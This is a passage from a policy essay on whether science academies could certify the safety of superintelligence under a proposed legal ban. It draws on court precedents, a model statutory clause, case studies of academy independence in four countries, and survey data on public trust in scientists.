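Leventhal also assigned the burden of proof partly by asking which mistake would be worse. The academy had estimated that a year's delay would add little pollution, whereas wrongly refusing the delay could disrupt an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended. He therefore made the EPA justify its prediction that the technology would work. An AI company could use this reasoning against a regulator by arguing that its models had passed every test and that only a government forecast suggested larger ones would be dangerous. To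 prevent this, Congress should require developers to prove safety.

David Bazelon, the court's chief judge, agreed with the result but admitted he could not tell whether the EPA's statistics were valid. He wanted the agency to let opposing experts challenge its methods before it decided, much as Weinberg wanted for trans-scientific questions. Judges reviewing a decision on superintelligence would have the same difficulty, so the law should require such a hearing.

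The court described the deadline for 1976 models as absolute. Congress then postponed it, eventually to 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide. Even if a law bars an agency from acting without the academy, a later Congress can change that law.

### What the Constitution allows

The private non-delegation doctrine bars Congress from handing government power to private parties, and the academy is a private corporation. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let part of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court allowed private boards to propose coal prices because a government commission could reject or change them.

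The Court drew the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecoms companies for a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. A private company estimates how much the fund will need, and challengers argued that this company was in effect setting a tax. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3, because the company only advises and the FCC makes the final decision.

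An academy finding that lifted a ban automatically would probably fail this test. The outcome is less certain for a finding that an agency needed before it could act. The agency could reject a favourable finding but, unlike the FCC with its contractor, could not overrule an unfavourable one. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit struck down a law that gave Amtrak, the passenger railway, an equal say with a federal agency in writing performance standards. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2015, but only because it considered Amtrak part of the government.

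Other precedents favour the academy. *Currin v. Wallace* (1939) upheld a law that brought federal inspection to a tobacco market only if two-thirds of the growers voted for it. The 1973 opinion on car emissions treated the academy's conclusion as a requirement without suggesting that this raised a constitutional problem. The academy, unlike the coal producers, would not be regulating its competitors. A court would probably uphold a law that required the academy's finding, but Congress shouldn't assume that it would.

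The Constitution also restricts who can appoint federal officers. Under *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is an officer, whom only the President, a court or the head of a department may appoint. The academy's own president appoints its committees. Later cases also require an officer to hold a continuing position, so members of a committee that disbands after one report may not be officers. A standing committee that reviewed AI every year would be more open to a legal challenge. The President could appoint its members instead, but then it would no longer be the academy's committee.

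Congress could avoid these problems by giving no agency the power to lift the ban. Each chamber could adopt a rule against voting on repeal until the academy had reported. But either chamber could waive its own rule, so the rule would put political pressure on legislators without binding them.

### A model clause

A ban has to prohibit something measurable, because nobody can identify a superintelligence before it exists. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, a limit that some existing models already exceed. If a US law used such a limit, the following clause could govern exceptions. Its percentages and periods are illustrative.

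1. The Secretary of Energy may permit a prohibited training run only if a National Academy of Sciences consensus study, published in the past 12 months and supported by two-thirds of its committee, finds that (a) at least 90% of experts in a representative survey agree that developers will build and use such a system safely and controllably, and (b) the evidence for this is sufficient.
2. The Secretary must also conclude, after a public hearing with cross-examination, that the study is sound and that the risk is below the limit set by Congress. The Secretary may refuse permission despite a favourable finding.
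3. The developer must prove safety. If the academy declines the study, reaches no finding or leaves part of the question unanswered, the prohibition stays to that extent.
4. If the academy reports serious new evidence of danger in any form, the Secretary must suspend the permission within 30 days or publish reasons for not doing so.
5. If a court strikes down any part of this section, the Secretary may not permit any prohibited training run.

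The fifth paragraph is there because courts often strike down one part of a law and keep the rest. Without it, if a court struck down only the academy's role, the Secretary could permit a run with no scientific finding.

### Testing the clause

The clause would have prevented some of the problems in the three cases. The EPA was able to quote whichever part of the academy's report on cars suited it, but a committee working under the clause would have to say whether each of two conditions was met. Requiring "sufficient" evidence would remove the discretion that kept high blood pressure off the veterans' list. The clause's fourth paragraph would give some force to a warning like the academies' 1999 letter on groundwater.

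Enforcement is a weaker point, because courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own. In the Yucca Mountain case, a man who lived 18 miles from the site could help bring the challenge, even though the waste might not reach his water for thousands of years. If the Secretary permitted a dangerous training run without a valid finding, the risk would fall on everyone alike, and judges might decide that nobody had the right to sue. A developer refused permission would find it much easier to sue. Congress could authorise citizens to sue, but the Constitution would still require them to show a concrete injury.

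If a federal department asked for the study, the academy's charter would require it to respond, but the academy could reply that the evidence did not support any finding. The ban would then continue, perhaps for decades, because of a private body's judgement. Courts could review the Secretary's decision but probably not the academy's. This arrangement is acceptable if Congress meant the ban to last until scientists could justify ending it, and Congress could repeal the law if it changed its mind.

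A single dissent would not block a finding under the clause, just as Pigford's did not stop the 1995 report from binding the EPA. An eight-to-seven split would block one, because the clause's first paragraph requires ten votes on a committee of 15. If the academy found the evidence sufficient only for systems trained with up to four times the computing power of those already tested, the Secretary could permit only those systems. But under the reasoning in the groundwater dispute, an agency might have claimed that it could decide as it liked on everything the academy had left out.

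The clause would also make the academy's work harder. If a single sentence in a report could release or block billions of dollars of investment, companies and officials would have far more reason to lobby over who sits on the committee and how its task is worded. Members might hesitate to write "sufficient" if they knew a training run would follow.

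## Government ties in the United States, Britain, Germany and China

If one sentence in an academy's report could release or block billions of dollars of investment, the government would care about the wording as much as any company. It would also have more ways than a company to influence that wording, because governments pay for much of academies' work, and in China the government runs the academy.

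| | United States | Britain | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy | National Academy of Sciences | Royal Society | Leopoldina | Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Legal status | Private nonprofit corporation with a charter from Congress | Self-governing charity with a royal charter | Registered association, national academy since 2008 | Public institution directly under the State Council, China's cabinet |
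| Who chooses the president | The members | The Fellows | The academy's senate | The government |
| Income from government | Nearly half in 2024 (all three National Academies) | More than half, most of it research funding that the Society passes on | Nearly all | Mostly public money |
| Who starts studies | Usually Congress, agencies or private sponsors | Mainly the Society | Mainly the academy | The government or the academy |
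| Example of contradicting the government | Climate science, 2025 | Face masks, 2020 | Bioenergy, 2012 | Rare, though some of its scientists opposed the Three Gorges Dam |

*Republican Lawmakers Suggest Cutting Off Funding for National Academies* (Zhang, 2026) is the source for the American funding share, and it lists the Departments of Transportation, Defense, and Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation as the main federal funders. In 2025 the academies' operating arm lost more than 40 federal contracts and about 200 staff. Its dispute with the government over climate science began the same year.

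### A climate study the government hadn't requested

In July 2025 the EPA proposed to withdraw its 2009 endangerment finding, which held that greenhouse gases threaten public health and was the legal basis for its climate rules. The proposal relied heavily on a Department of Energy report by five researchers who questioned mainstream climate science. The academies announced their fast-track review of the same evidence nine days after the proposal. They paid for the review themselves, though they usually work at the request of agencies or Congress, according to Ars Technica's *National Academies to fast-track a new climate assessment* (2025).

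When the review came out in September, the committee's chair, the molecular biologist Shirley Tilghman, said that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that newer evidence had strengthened it. E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump* reported that the review's authors and reviewers included former Trump administration officials and researchers with ties to the fossil fuel industry.

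Before the report appeared, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, had called the decision to do the study "a blatant partisan act to undermine the Trump administration" and asked for documents. In April 2026 the House Science Committee began its own inquiry into the study's speed, private funding and choice of members. The committee also questioned the academies' exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

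The EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026 even though the academies had contradicted the government on the science. The final version dropped the EPA's attack on climate science and argued instead that the agency lacked the legal authority to regulate and that American cuts would achieve little, according to Guillén (2026), in *House Republicans target National Academies climate report*. The academies' report may have contributed to that change, though the EPA's lawyers may just have thought the legal arguments were safer. A government that wanted superintelligence could likewise respond to an unfavourable report by justifying its decision on other grounds, such as competition with China.

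### The climate chapter in the judges' manual

The next dispute was over the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the academies produce jointly with the Federal Judicial Center, the body that educates federal judges. Its fourth edition, published on December 31, 2025, was the first with a chapter on climate science. Part of the chapter covered attribution science, which estimates how much climate change contributed to a particular heatwave or flood. This matters to judges because American states, cities and counties are suing oil companies for damage from climate change.

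In January 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general asked the judicial center to withdraw the chapter, which they considered biased towards the plaintiffs. The center removed it on February 6. Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, refused to take it off the academies' website. The attorneys general turned to the Trump administration in March. In May, 11 Republican members of Congress asked the White House to investigate whether to debar the academies, which would stop them from receiving federal grants and contracts. Russ Vought, the White House budget director, replied "On it" to a social media post about the request.

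Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton of Columbia University, who wrote the chapter, responded that outside scientists and judges had reviewed it, as had staff of both institutions, and that it had met the same standards as every other chapter (Mogensen, *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge’s manual*). Other contributors to the manual wrote an open letter supporting them, and 16 Democratic lawmakers asked the judicial center to restore the chapter.

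Emails that the House Judiciary Committee released on September 30 made the chapter harder to defend. Roger Pielke Jr. describes them in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*. He is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute and a long-standing critic of how the academies handled the chapter, but he reproduces many of the emails. In December 2022 an adviser to the academies invited Michael Burger, who directs a climate law centre at Columbia, to write the chapter and base it on a law review article he had co-authored. Burger also worked with a law firm that represents many of the governments suing oil companies. He disclosed this, and in March 2023 the judicial center told him, on behalf of the committee overseeing the manual, that he should not be an author. The next day he assured Wentz and Horton that he would keep contributing "behind the scenes", and in April he edited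 a draft.

Pielke calls this ghost authorship. He estimates that more than 40% of the text in the sections on extreme weather came from the article, word for word or lightly reworded. Wentz had written to the Wall Street Journal in March that Burger wrote none of the text and that she and Horton had originally written the borrowed passages. That could be true of the borrowed passages, but it leaves out Burger's edits to the new draft. One of the reviewers was a colleague of all three at the same centre.

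The overseers identified a conflict of interest and tried to remove it, but the person with the conflict kept working on the text. This doesn't mean the chapter's climate science was wrong. But if an AI company's lawyer had edited a chapter on superintelligence after agreeing to step aside, few critics of the company would accept the text as sound.

The manual differs from a consensus study because named authors write each chapter. Heins reports in *An Old Climate Lawyers’ Legacy* that Neil Shubin, McNutt's successor, has said the chapter went through a different process from the academies' ordinary reports. Readers might not notice the difference when both come from the same institution.

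### The president's order and the academy's retreat

On July 16, 2026, the academies published a full consensus study of attribution science. Its committee had been under pressure since its first meeting in November 2024. *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the academies removed one member, a scientist at an advocacy group, on the same day in January 2025 that an oil industry blog criticised her. Another resigned because she feared that conservative groups and the administration would "go after" the panel. House Republicans complained that other members had taken part in climate education for judges, and that the Bezos Earth Fund and another foundation with environmental sympathies had helped pay for the study.

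Some of those complaints were reasonable questions about balance. But the resignation suggests that pressure could weaken a committee on superintelligence without any change to its budget. A young alignment researcher who depends on grants may decline to serve, and readers of the report would probably never learn why.

Three days after the report came out, Donald Trump accused the academy on social media of publishing "fraudulent, biased, and misleading" manuals. He wrote, "I hereby order Federal Suspension and Debarment Officials to review this conduct", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *'Fraudulent, Biased And Misleading'*. The academies replied that they remained committed to independent, objective advice.

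On August 7, the National Academy of Sciences took the chapter off its website. In *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026), it announced an independent review of how the chapter came about, "not about the validity of climate science". Clark (2026) reported in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* that a spokesperson expected the review to finish by the fall, but that the academy did not say who would conduct it.

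The academy's statement did not mention the president. Its leadership had changed in July, and the emails released later suggest that there was something to investigate. But the academy left the chapter up for six months after the judicial center withdrew its copy, then removed it 19 days after the president threatened its funding. To show that it was acting on the evidence, the academy could have left the chapter up with a warning until the reviewers had finished. Because it didn't, both sides could reasonably think that the threat had worked.

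Debarment is supposed to protect the government from dishonest or incompetent contractors, not to punish them. An organisation can normally contest the facts before an official decides, and the official is meant to decide based on the record. This is harder when a president has already announced that the organisation committed fraud. David Robbins, a lawyer at Jenner & Block, said in Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies* (2026) that it "gets complicated" when a president seems to have reached a conclusion. The president's intervention might even help the academy if it had to challenge a debarment in court.

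### The demand for documents

On August 28 Comer returned to the fast-track climate review of 2025. The academy had given his committee nearly 1,500 pages, and he now wanted the material it had withheld. His letter to Shubin, Comer (2026), accuses the academy of deciding the result in advance to help people who would challenge the EPA in court.

One piece of Comer's evidence doesn't support this. He quotes a press release "announcing the review" which called the harm from greenhouse gases "beyond scientific dispute". But his footnote dates the release to September 17, the day the academies published the finished report, so the phrase summarized the report's findings.

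The private emails are stronger evidence. A week before the launch, McNutt asked a donor, Carol Cicerone, to let the academy use an endowment in her and her husband's names. McNutt told her that the EPA was relying on "a very biased report from a handful of climate deniers". Cicerone agreed to pay for a report "on the continuing need for CO2 reduction". Both Cicerone and McNutt, who approves provisional committees as the academy's president, seem to have expected a particular answer. An internal memo also listed Congress and "the Courts" among the intended audiences, but that is less damning, since academies usually write for decision-makers.

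McNutt's emails seem to conflict with the academies' rule against foregone conclusions. But she did not write the report, and the evidence was so extensive that a competent committee would very probably have reached the same conclusion whoever paid for it. That defence would not work for a study of superintelligence, because there is so little direct evidence. An email in which the academy's president mocked one side would be enough to make many readers reject the result.

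Comer also asked about Inez Fung, a climate scientist. The academy kept her off the committee because her earlier work raised concerns about bias, then appointed her as a reviewer. This may have been sensible, since reviewers don't write the findings and the academy may want their strong opinions. But the academy refused to release the documents explaining the decision. It also withheld the minutes of closed meetings and its staff's discussions of members' conflicts of interest, claiming they were privileged and citing the First Amendment.

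The House Science Committee had already rejected broad claims of this kind in July, when it said that the academies must justify withholding each document. Comer set a deadline of September 11 and threatened to use compulsory process, which usually means a subpoena. He argued that Congress had created the academy, so it was entitled to see any of its internal records. Such access would do much to end the closed deliberation that makes it easier for members to change their minds. However, the academies' secrecy about conflicts of interest has harmed them in three disputes, over pain, crops and climate. They could publish their reasons for accepting or rejecting each candidate without publishing the debate over the findings.

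By early December 2026 most of this was unresolved. No debarment seems to have followed the president's order, and the academy had not published its review of the chapter by October, according to Heins's *Climate Lawfare's Next Chapter* (2026). The House Judiciary Committee's *A Climate of Bias* (2026) announced a hearing on efforts to influence judges in climate cases. Neither of the two listed witnesses was from the academies, and one, West Virginia attorney general John McCuskey, had led the original complaint about the chapter. The hearing later moved from November 19 to December 1, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Federal Scientist Shared Draft Climate Lesson For Judges*. Heins notes that Democrats are due to take over the House committees in January 2027. The congressional inquiries may then stop, but the executive branch will still have the power to debar the academies.

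### Advice on AI from the president's own council

In October 2026 the Trump administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, decided at its first meeting to commission a scientific report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology rather than from the academies. The report will cover risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV, which cites a White House account. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules, and Trump has rejected calls for more regulation of AI.

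The president chooses the council's members and can replace them, and a finding that AI was safe would suit him, so the council is a poor judge of the consensus condition. It does have some advantages over an academy. It can quickly advise people who have asked for its advice, and it is subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which has stricter rules on open meetings. A warning from the council would also carry unusual weight, because it would go against what the president has said he wants.

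Congress could still ask the academies for a separate study. If the two bodies disagreed, officials would probably cite the council's report.

### The Royal Society and Elon Musk

The Royal Society gets more than half of its income from the British government, a larger share than its American counterpart gets, but most of this money pays for research fellowships that the Society awards. The Fellows elect its president and Council, and ministers have no say. A government angry about one of the Society's reports could cut the grant, but much of the damage would fall on young researchers in British universities.

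The Royal Society has publicly disagreed with ministers. In May 2020 a group it had convened recommended that the public wear face masks, a week before the government began to advise this in England. That July the Society's president, Venki Ramakrishnan, said Britain was "way behind" many other countries on masks. The Society has also repeatedly criticised the high cost of British visas for foreign scientists.

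The Royal Society had more trouble with one of its own Fellows, Elon Musk, whom it elected in 2018 for his work on rockets and electric cars. He has since founded xAI, which makes the Grok models. In August 2024, during riots in England, some Fellows complained that his social media posts were inflammatory and broke the code of conduct, which forbids Fellows to bring the Society into disrepute. The Society took legal advice and did not act. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, resigned her fellowship in protest that November, and Andrew Millar, a biologist at Edinburgh, followed in February 2025.

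By then Musk was a senior adviser to Trump and was helping to cut the budgets of American science agencies. Stephen Curry, a structural biologist who is not a Fellow, wrote an open letter questioning the Society's silence, and thousands of scientists signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Fellow, called for Musk's expulsion because of the harm to American science. The Fellows discussed the matter at a meeting in March 2025. The Council then decided against disciplinary action because it was concerned that judging Fellows' political views and conduct might do more harm than good.

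There is a good case for that decision. If the Society expelled people for their politics, it would be harder to claim that its reports were neutral, and anything it later published about xAI could look like part of a feud. But the critics objected to conduct as well as opinions, and a code is worth little if the Society will not enforce it against a famous Fellow.

Musk's fellowship gives him limited influence over a study of superintelligence, since he has one vote among more than a thousand and no automatic place in any working group. The Society's hesitation over him is more instructive. It had no grant from him to lose, but it did have reasons to avoid a fight with a powerful man who was then part of a foreign government.

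### The Leopoldina and the hard lockdown

The Leopoldina, founded in 1652, depends more on public money than the American or British academy does. The German federal government provides 80% of its core funding, and Saxony-Anhalt, the state where it is based, provides the rest. The academy nevertheless chooses most of its own subjects, and its senate elects the president.

In 2012 the Leopoldina used its freedom to criticise a policy that Germany was spending heavily to support. One of its working groups concluded that, except for waste, using biomass for energy on a large scale was not a sensible option for a country like Germany. The government went on supporting bioenergy, and the academy kept its funding.

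The Leopoldina attracted far more criticism when it agreed with the chancellor. On December 8, 2020, with coronavirus infections rising, it published a short statement calling for a hard lockdown over the holidays, with compulsory school attendance ending from December 14 and most shops closed from Christmas Eve until at least January 10. The academy said it was absolutely necessary "from a scientific point of view" to cut infections quickly through a hard lockdown. Angela Merkel, who wanted tighter rules than several state governments did, cited the advice in parliament the next day. Federal and state leaders agreed on a lockdown that weekend, and it began on December 16.

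Michael Esfeld, a philosopher of science at Lausanne and a member of the Leopoldina, protested to its president that experts disagreed about whether a lockdown would do more good than harm, and that no scientific finding could make a political measure necessary. Other critics objected that the head of the Robert Koch Institute, the government's public health agency, was one of the authors, so that the government was partly taking advice from itself.

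Esfeld was right about the wording. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but not how much lost schooling was justified to prevent them. Merkel put it more appropriately when she told parliament that 590 deaths in a day was, in her view, not acceptable, a judgement she was entitled to make as an elected politician. The academy could have written that a lockdown was necessary if the government wanted to bring infections down quickly, which would have been as useful to Merkel and easier to defend.

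However, the academy was advising in an emergency, and a careful study would have come after the hospitals were full. Agreeing with a government is also not evidence that the government dictated the advice. But outsiders had little way to tell whether it had in this case, and a long record of disagreeing with the government only partly reassures people who dislike the latest recommendation. A German academy that declared superintelligence safe while its government was trying to attract AI investors would meet the same suspicion.

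### The Chinese Academy of Sciences as developer and judge

Like the other three academies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences elects eminent scientists as academicians and advises the government, but it also runs more than 100 research institutes and has tens of thousands of employees. The State Council appoints its president. Hou Jianguo, who became president in December 2020, also led the Communist Party group that directs the academy.

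Several institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences work on AI. The Institute of Automation in Beijing has developed Zidong Taichu, a family of large models that handle text, images and sound. The founders of Cambricon, a maker of AI chips, came from the Institute of Computing Technology, whose investment company has been one of Cambricon's largest shareholders. If the academy ruled on whether superintelligence was safe, it could be assessing its own models and the customers of a company it had a stake in. Under the American rules, their jobs alone would give most of the scientists at those institutes a conflict of interest.

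The Chinese Academy of Sciences could reduce this problem by choosing academicians from universities, but the government would still appoint the person in charge of both the developers and the judges. China would do better to give the job of judging safety to a committee outside the academy, though almost any Chinese institution with enough expertise depends on the state.

In 2014 the academy began accepting nominations for new academicians only from existing academicians and scientific societies, and no longer from ministries, local governments and employers. It also gave all academicians a vote in the final round. These changes made its elections more like those of the American and British academies. In September 2022 a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping approved further reforms, meant to make the title more of an academic honour and less of a source of privilege, and to choose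 more people from major national projects. Choosing more people from these projects could bring in more scientists who have built AI for the state, since AI is a national priority.

Some of the academy's scientists have warned bluntly about AI. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could pose a risk of human extinction, and that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University and an academician, co-wrote a 2024 *Science* article with Hinton and Bengio that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

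These statements show that Chinese scientists can discuss extreme risks openly, but not that the academy would contradict its government, because an official Chinese framework for AI safety also lists loss of control as a danger. A better test of that would be a case in which the state had already committed to a project.

In the late 1980s the Chinese government had 412 experts assess the plan to build the Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze. Nine of them refused to sign their groups' conclusions, including Hou Xueyu, an ecologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who thought the damage would outweigh the benefits. Other ecologists at the academy had also raised serious concerns. Its scientists could dissent, but the academy itself helped write a 1992 environmental assessment that accepted the project. The national legislature approved the dam that year, although about a third of the delegates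 voted against it or abstained.

### Money is a poor guide to courage

How a government normally responds to criticism may affect an academy's boldness more than how much funding it provides. Germany's federal government kept funding the Leopoldina after the academy's bioenergy report criticised one of its energy policies. The American academy gets about half its income from non-government sources, yet it withdrew a chapter within weeks of a threat. Based only on the share of income that comes from government, one would expect the American academy to be the boldest of the four and the Leopoldina to be almost as cautious as the Chinese academy.

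The American case also shows that paying for its own study does not make an academy independent. The endowment paid for the climate review, so no agency could refuse to fund it or hold back an instalment. But the academies could still lose their other federal contracts, including unrelated work on roads and medicine. The private money was also a problem because the donor expected a particular answer.

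An academy's need for money does not by itself determine whether it speaks up. McNutt kept the climate chapter online in early 2026 even though the academies had already lost more than 40 contracts, while the Royal Society avoided a confrontation with Musk although he paid it nothing. Anyone choosing an academy to judge superintelligence should therefore check not only its accounts but also whether it has told its government something unwelcome about a project the government had already paid for, and whether it kept the report in print afterwards.

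Congress could make this easier by protecting the academy's other work. A law commissioning a study of superintelligence could pay for it in full at the start and forbid agencies to cancel the academy's contracts or begin debarment because of the study's findings. Agencies could still act on evidence of fraud after an ordinary hearing. A hostile administration could retaliate in other ways, such as by not renewing contracts, so the academies should also build a reserve large enough to keep their staff for a year or two without federal money.

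## Public and partisan trust in science academies

Even an academy that could survive without federal money would need people to believe its verdict. If half the country distrusted it, Congress would find it hard to lift a ban on superintelligence on the academy's advice, and perhaps just as hard to keep one. Polls give some idea of who would accept a verdict, though they can't show whether it is right.

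### Confidence in scientists and in the academy

Pollsters usually ask Americans about scientists in general. According to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (2026), 77% of adults are at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public's best interests. The survey of 5,111 people had a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. Axios's *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024) gave earlier figures of 87% in April 2020, 73% in 2023 and 76% in 2024. Confidence has regained less than a third of what it lost between 2020 and 2023.

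Pew Research Center found that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, a gap that has been about the same size since 2021. Far fewer in each party (58% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans) thought in 2024 that scientists were better than other people at deciding policy on scientific issues, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2024). Many people in both parties seem to trust scientists' intentions without wanting them in charge. That is another reason for an academy to estimate the risk of superintelligence and leave Congress to decide how much risk is acceptable.

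In February 2026, the month the EPA repealed its endangerment finding, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,650 US adults whose conclusion they would be more likely to accept if the National Academy of Sciences and the EPA disagreed about the causes of climate change (*Stark Divide*, 2026). The academy got 30% and the EPA 14%, while 20% would accept neither and 36% were unsure.

Some of the 36% who were unsure may know the academy and simply dislike the choice. When the choice was between the American Medical Association and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on the safety of a vaccine, 34% were unsure, even though most Americans have probably heard of both. Other respondents may have picked the academy because its name sounded scientific. A better survey would first ask people whether they had heard of the academy.

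Trust in government agencies also seems to depend on who runs them. In the same survey, 67% of people had confidence in career scientists at the federal health agencies, but only 43% had confidence in the agencies' leaders. Confidence in the CDC fell from 76% in February 2024 to 60% two years later. If a law let a cabinet secretary permit a training run after a favourable academy report, many people might trust the report but distrust the secretary's decision.

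These are American figures, and Britons may see the Royal Society quite differently.

### Competence, honesty and neutrality

People might distrust a committee because they think its members know their subject but hide inconvenient results, or because they think the members are honest but notice only the evidence that suits their politics. Pew's question about acting in the public's best interests is mainly about motives and doesn't separate these doubts. The question about the academy and the EPA mixes them together.

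*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) did separate them. In national surveys, Americans rated scientists on 13 statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives some of the average scores; higher is more favourable.

| | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
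| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Able to overcome bias | 2.77 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Of these measures, trustworthiness is the closest to honesty. AI scientists score 0.26 points below scientists in general on competence, but 0.59 points below them on trustworthiness. An academy that responded to public doubts by appointing more famous AI researchers would therefore add competence, the quality people question least. Strict rules on shareholdings and full disclosure would address the doubts more directly. However, respondents may have been thinking of company engineers, and might rate a mixed committee of academics and safety engineers more favorably.

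The public also rates scientists in other fields lower on neutrality than on competence. Lab Manager's *Less than Half the US Public Believes That Scientists Can Overcome Human Biases* describes an article by members of the National Academies' Strategic Council, who found that the public doubts that scientists live up to the norms they profess. In February 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 57% of respondents trusted medical scientists "some" or "a lot" to be open about who pays for their work.

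### Who reads the reports

Hicks, Zullo and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread use of National Academies consensus reports by the American public*, studied people who had downloaded reports from the National Academies. The Academies made their reports free in 2011 and began asking people how they would use them. By February 2020, people in the United States had left about 1.6 million comments. The researchers sorted a sample by hand and used it to train a language model, which then put every comment into one of 64 categories.

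About 48% of the comments concerned research, teaching or study. Another 18% were about government and other public work, 17% about general activities such as learning about a topic or sharing a report, 10% about personal use and 6% about professional use. Veterans working on disability claims left 0.4% of the comments, and some were using the Agent Orange reports. Other comments came from hospital chaplains who downloaded a report on dying and science fiction writers who wanted to know about severe space weather.

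Hicks and colleagues see this as evidence that the public looks for good information, which is probably true of these readers. But the comments record what people planned to do with a report, not whether they finished or believed it. There were only 22% as many comments as downloads, although the commenters resembled other downloaders in location and type of organisation. Nobody knows their party, age or income. The data also end just before the pandemic, so they miss the later fall in confidence.

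The study shows nothing about people who never download a report, which is nearly everyone. The 2016 report on genetically engineered crops, one of the 25 most popular, had about 21,000 American downloads by February 2020, fewer than one for every 10,000 adults. The 2011 pain report had about 17,000, but drug companies and officials spread its figure of 100 million Americans in chronic pain to far more people. Most people would likewise hear about a verdict on superintelligence from a headline or a politician.

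### Does a statement of consensus change minds?

The headline on an academy's verdict would probably be that scientists agree. Psychologists have tested this kind of message on climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 10,527 people in the summer of 2023. Participants first estimated what percentage of climate scientists agreed that human-caused climate change was happening. A third then read that 97% do. Another third also read that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. The rest read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing twice a day. After reading an unrelated paragraph as a distraction, everyone estimated the percentage again and answered questions about their own views.

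The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

An effect of 0.47 means, roughly, that the average person who read the message gave a higher estimate than 68% of those who didn't. For an effect of 0.06, the figure is about 52%, where 50% would mean no effect. The result for public action was so small that the data slightly favoured no effect. Overall, the message taught people what scientists thought but changed most people's own opinions little.

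The message did not backfire among right-leaning people or those who distrusted climate scientists. They revised their estimates slightly more than others, apparently because their initial estimates were further from 97%. But the samples were not representative, since 68% of participants had a degree and 82% lived in towns or cities. Većkalov and colleagues note that their results were close to those of earlier studies, many of which used representative American samples.

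Research on genetically modified food offers the closest parallel to a safety verdict. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* links people's beliefs about the safety of such food to how much they think scientists agree about it. It also notes that some experiments changed people's view of the consensus without changing their own beliefs.

A consensus on superintelligence would be harder to communicate. Participants in the climate experiment had heard about the subject for years, and the 97% came from a large body of published research, whereas a survey of AI researchers would measure their forecasts. Adding the 88% figure did not make people more worried or supportive of action. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that 88% may not sound like enough agreement, though participants' guesses were already close to it. If they are right, a finding that 90% of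 experts expect superintelligence to be safe might impress few people, and some would ask about the other 10%.

*Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging* tested messages about medicinal cannabis and found that citing agreement among scientists is more persuasive than saying there is substantial evidence. It adds that the public does not broadly understand what a scientific consensus is. Many readers would therefore take "consensus study" to mean that the whole field agreed, when only the committee had. The academy should put the survey percentage and the committee's size in the first paragraph of its press release.

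### What *Nature* lost by endorsing Biden

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Floyd Zhang's *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023) describes an experiment on the endorsement's effects. In summer 2021 Zhang, then at Stanford University, recruited 4,260 American adults. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

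Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. When Zhang offered all participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants, 23% of the Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for one from *Nature*, compared with 37% of those who had read about the design. The endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* rose by 0.11 at most, and hardly anyone changed their mind about either candidate.

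The rating for being informed fell more, although an endorsement is poor evidence of how much a journal's editors know about vaccines. People apparently don't judge competence separately from neutrality once they think a source has taken the other side. An academy that seemed partisan could therefore also lose its reputation for expertise.

Zhang questioned people only once, so the effect may have faded within days. It was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure *Nature* had made one, so surprise seems to have increased it. An academy's report on risk is also much less political than advice on how to vote. Zhang cites an earlier experiment in which scientists who argued for particular climate policies lost little or no credibility. His result is a better guide to the effect of an academy's president campaigning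 for or against a ban than to the effect of the report.

### "Safe", "not safe" and the two parties

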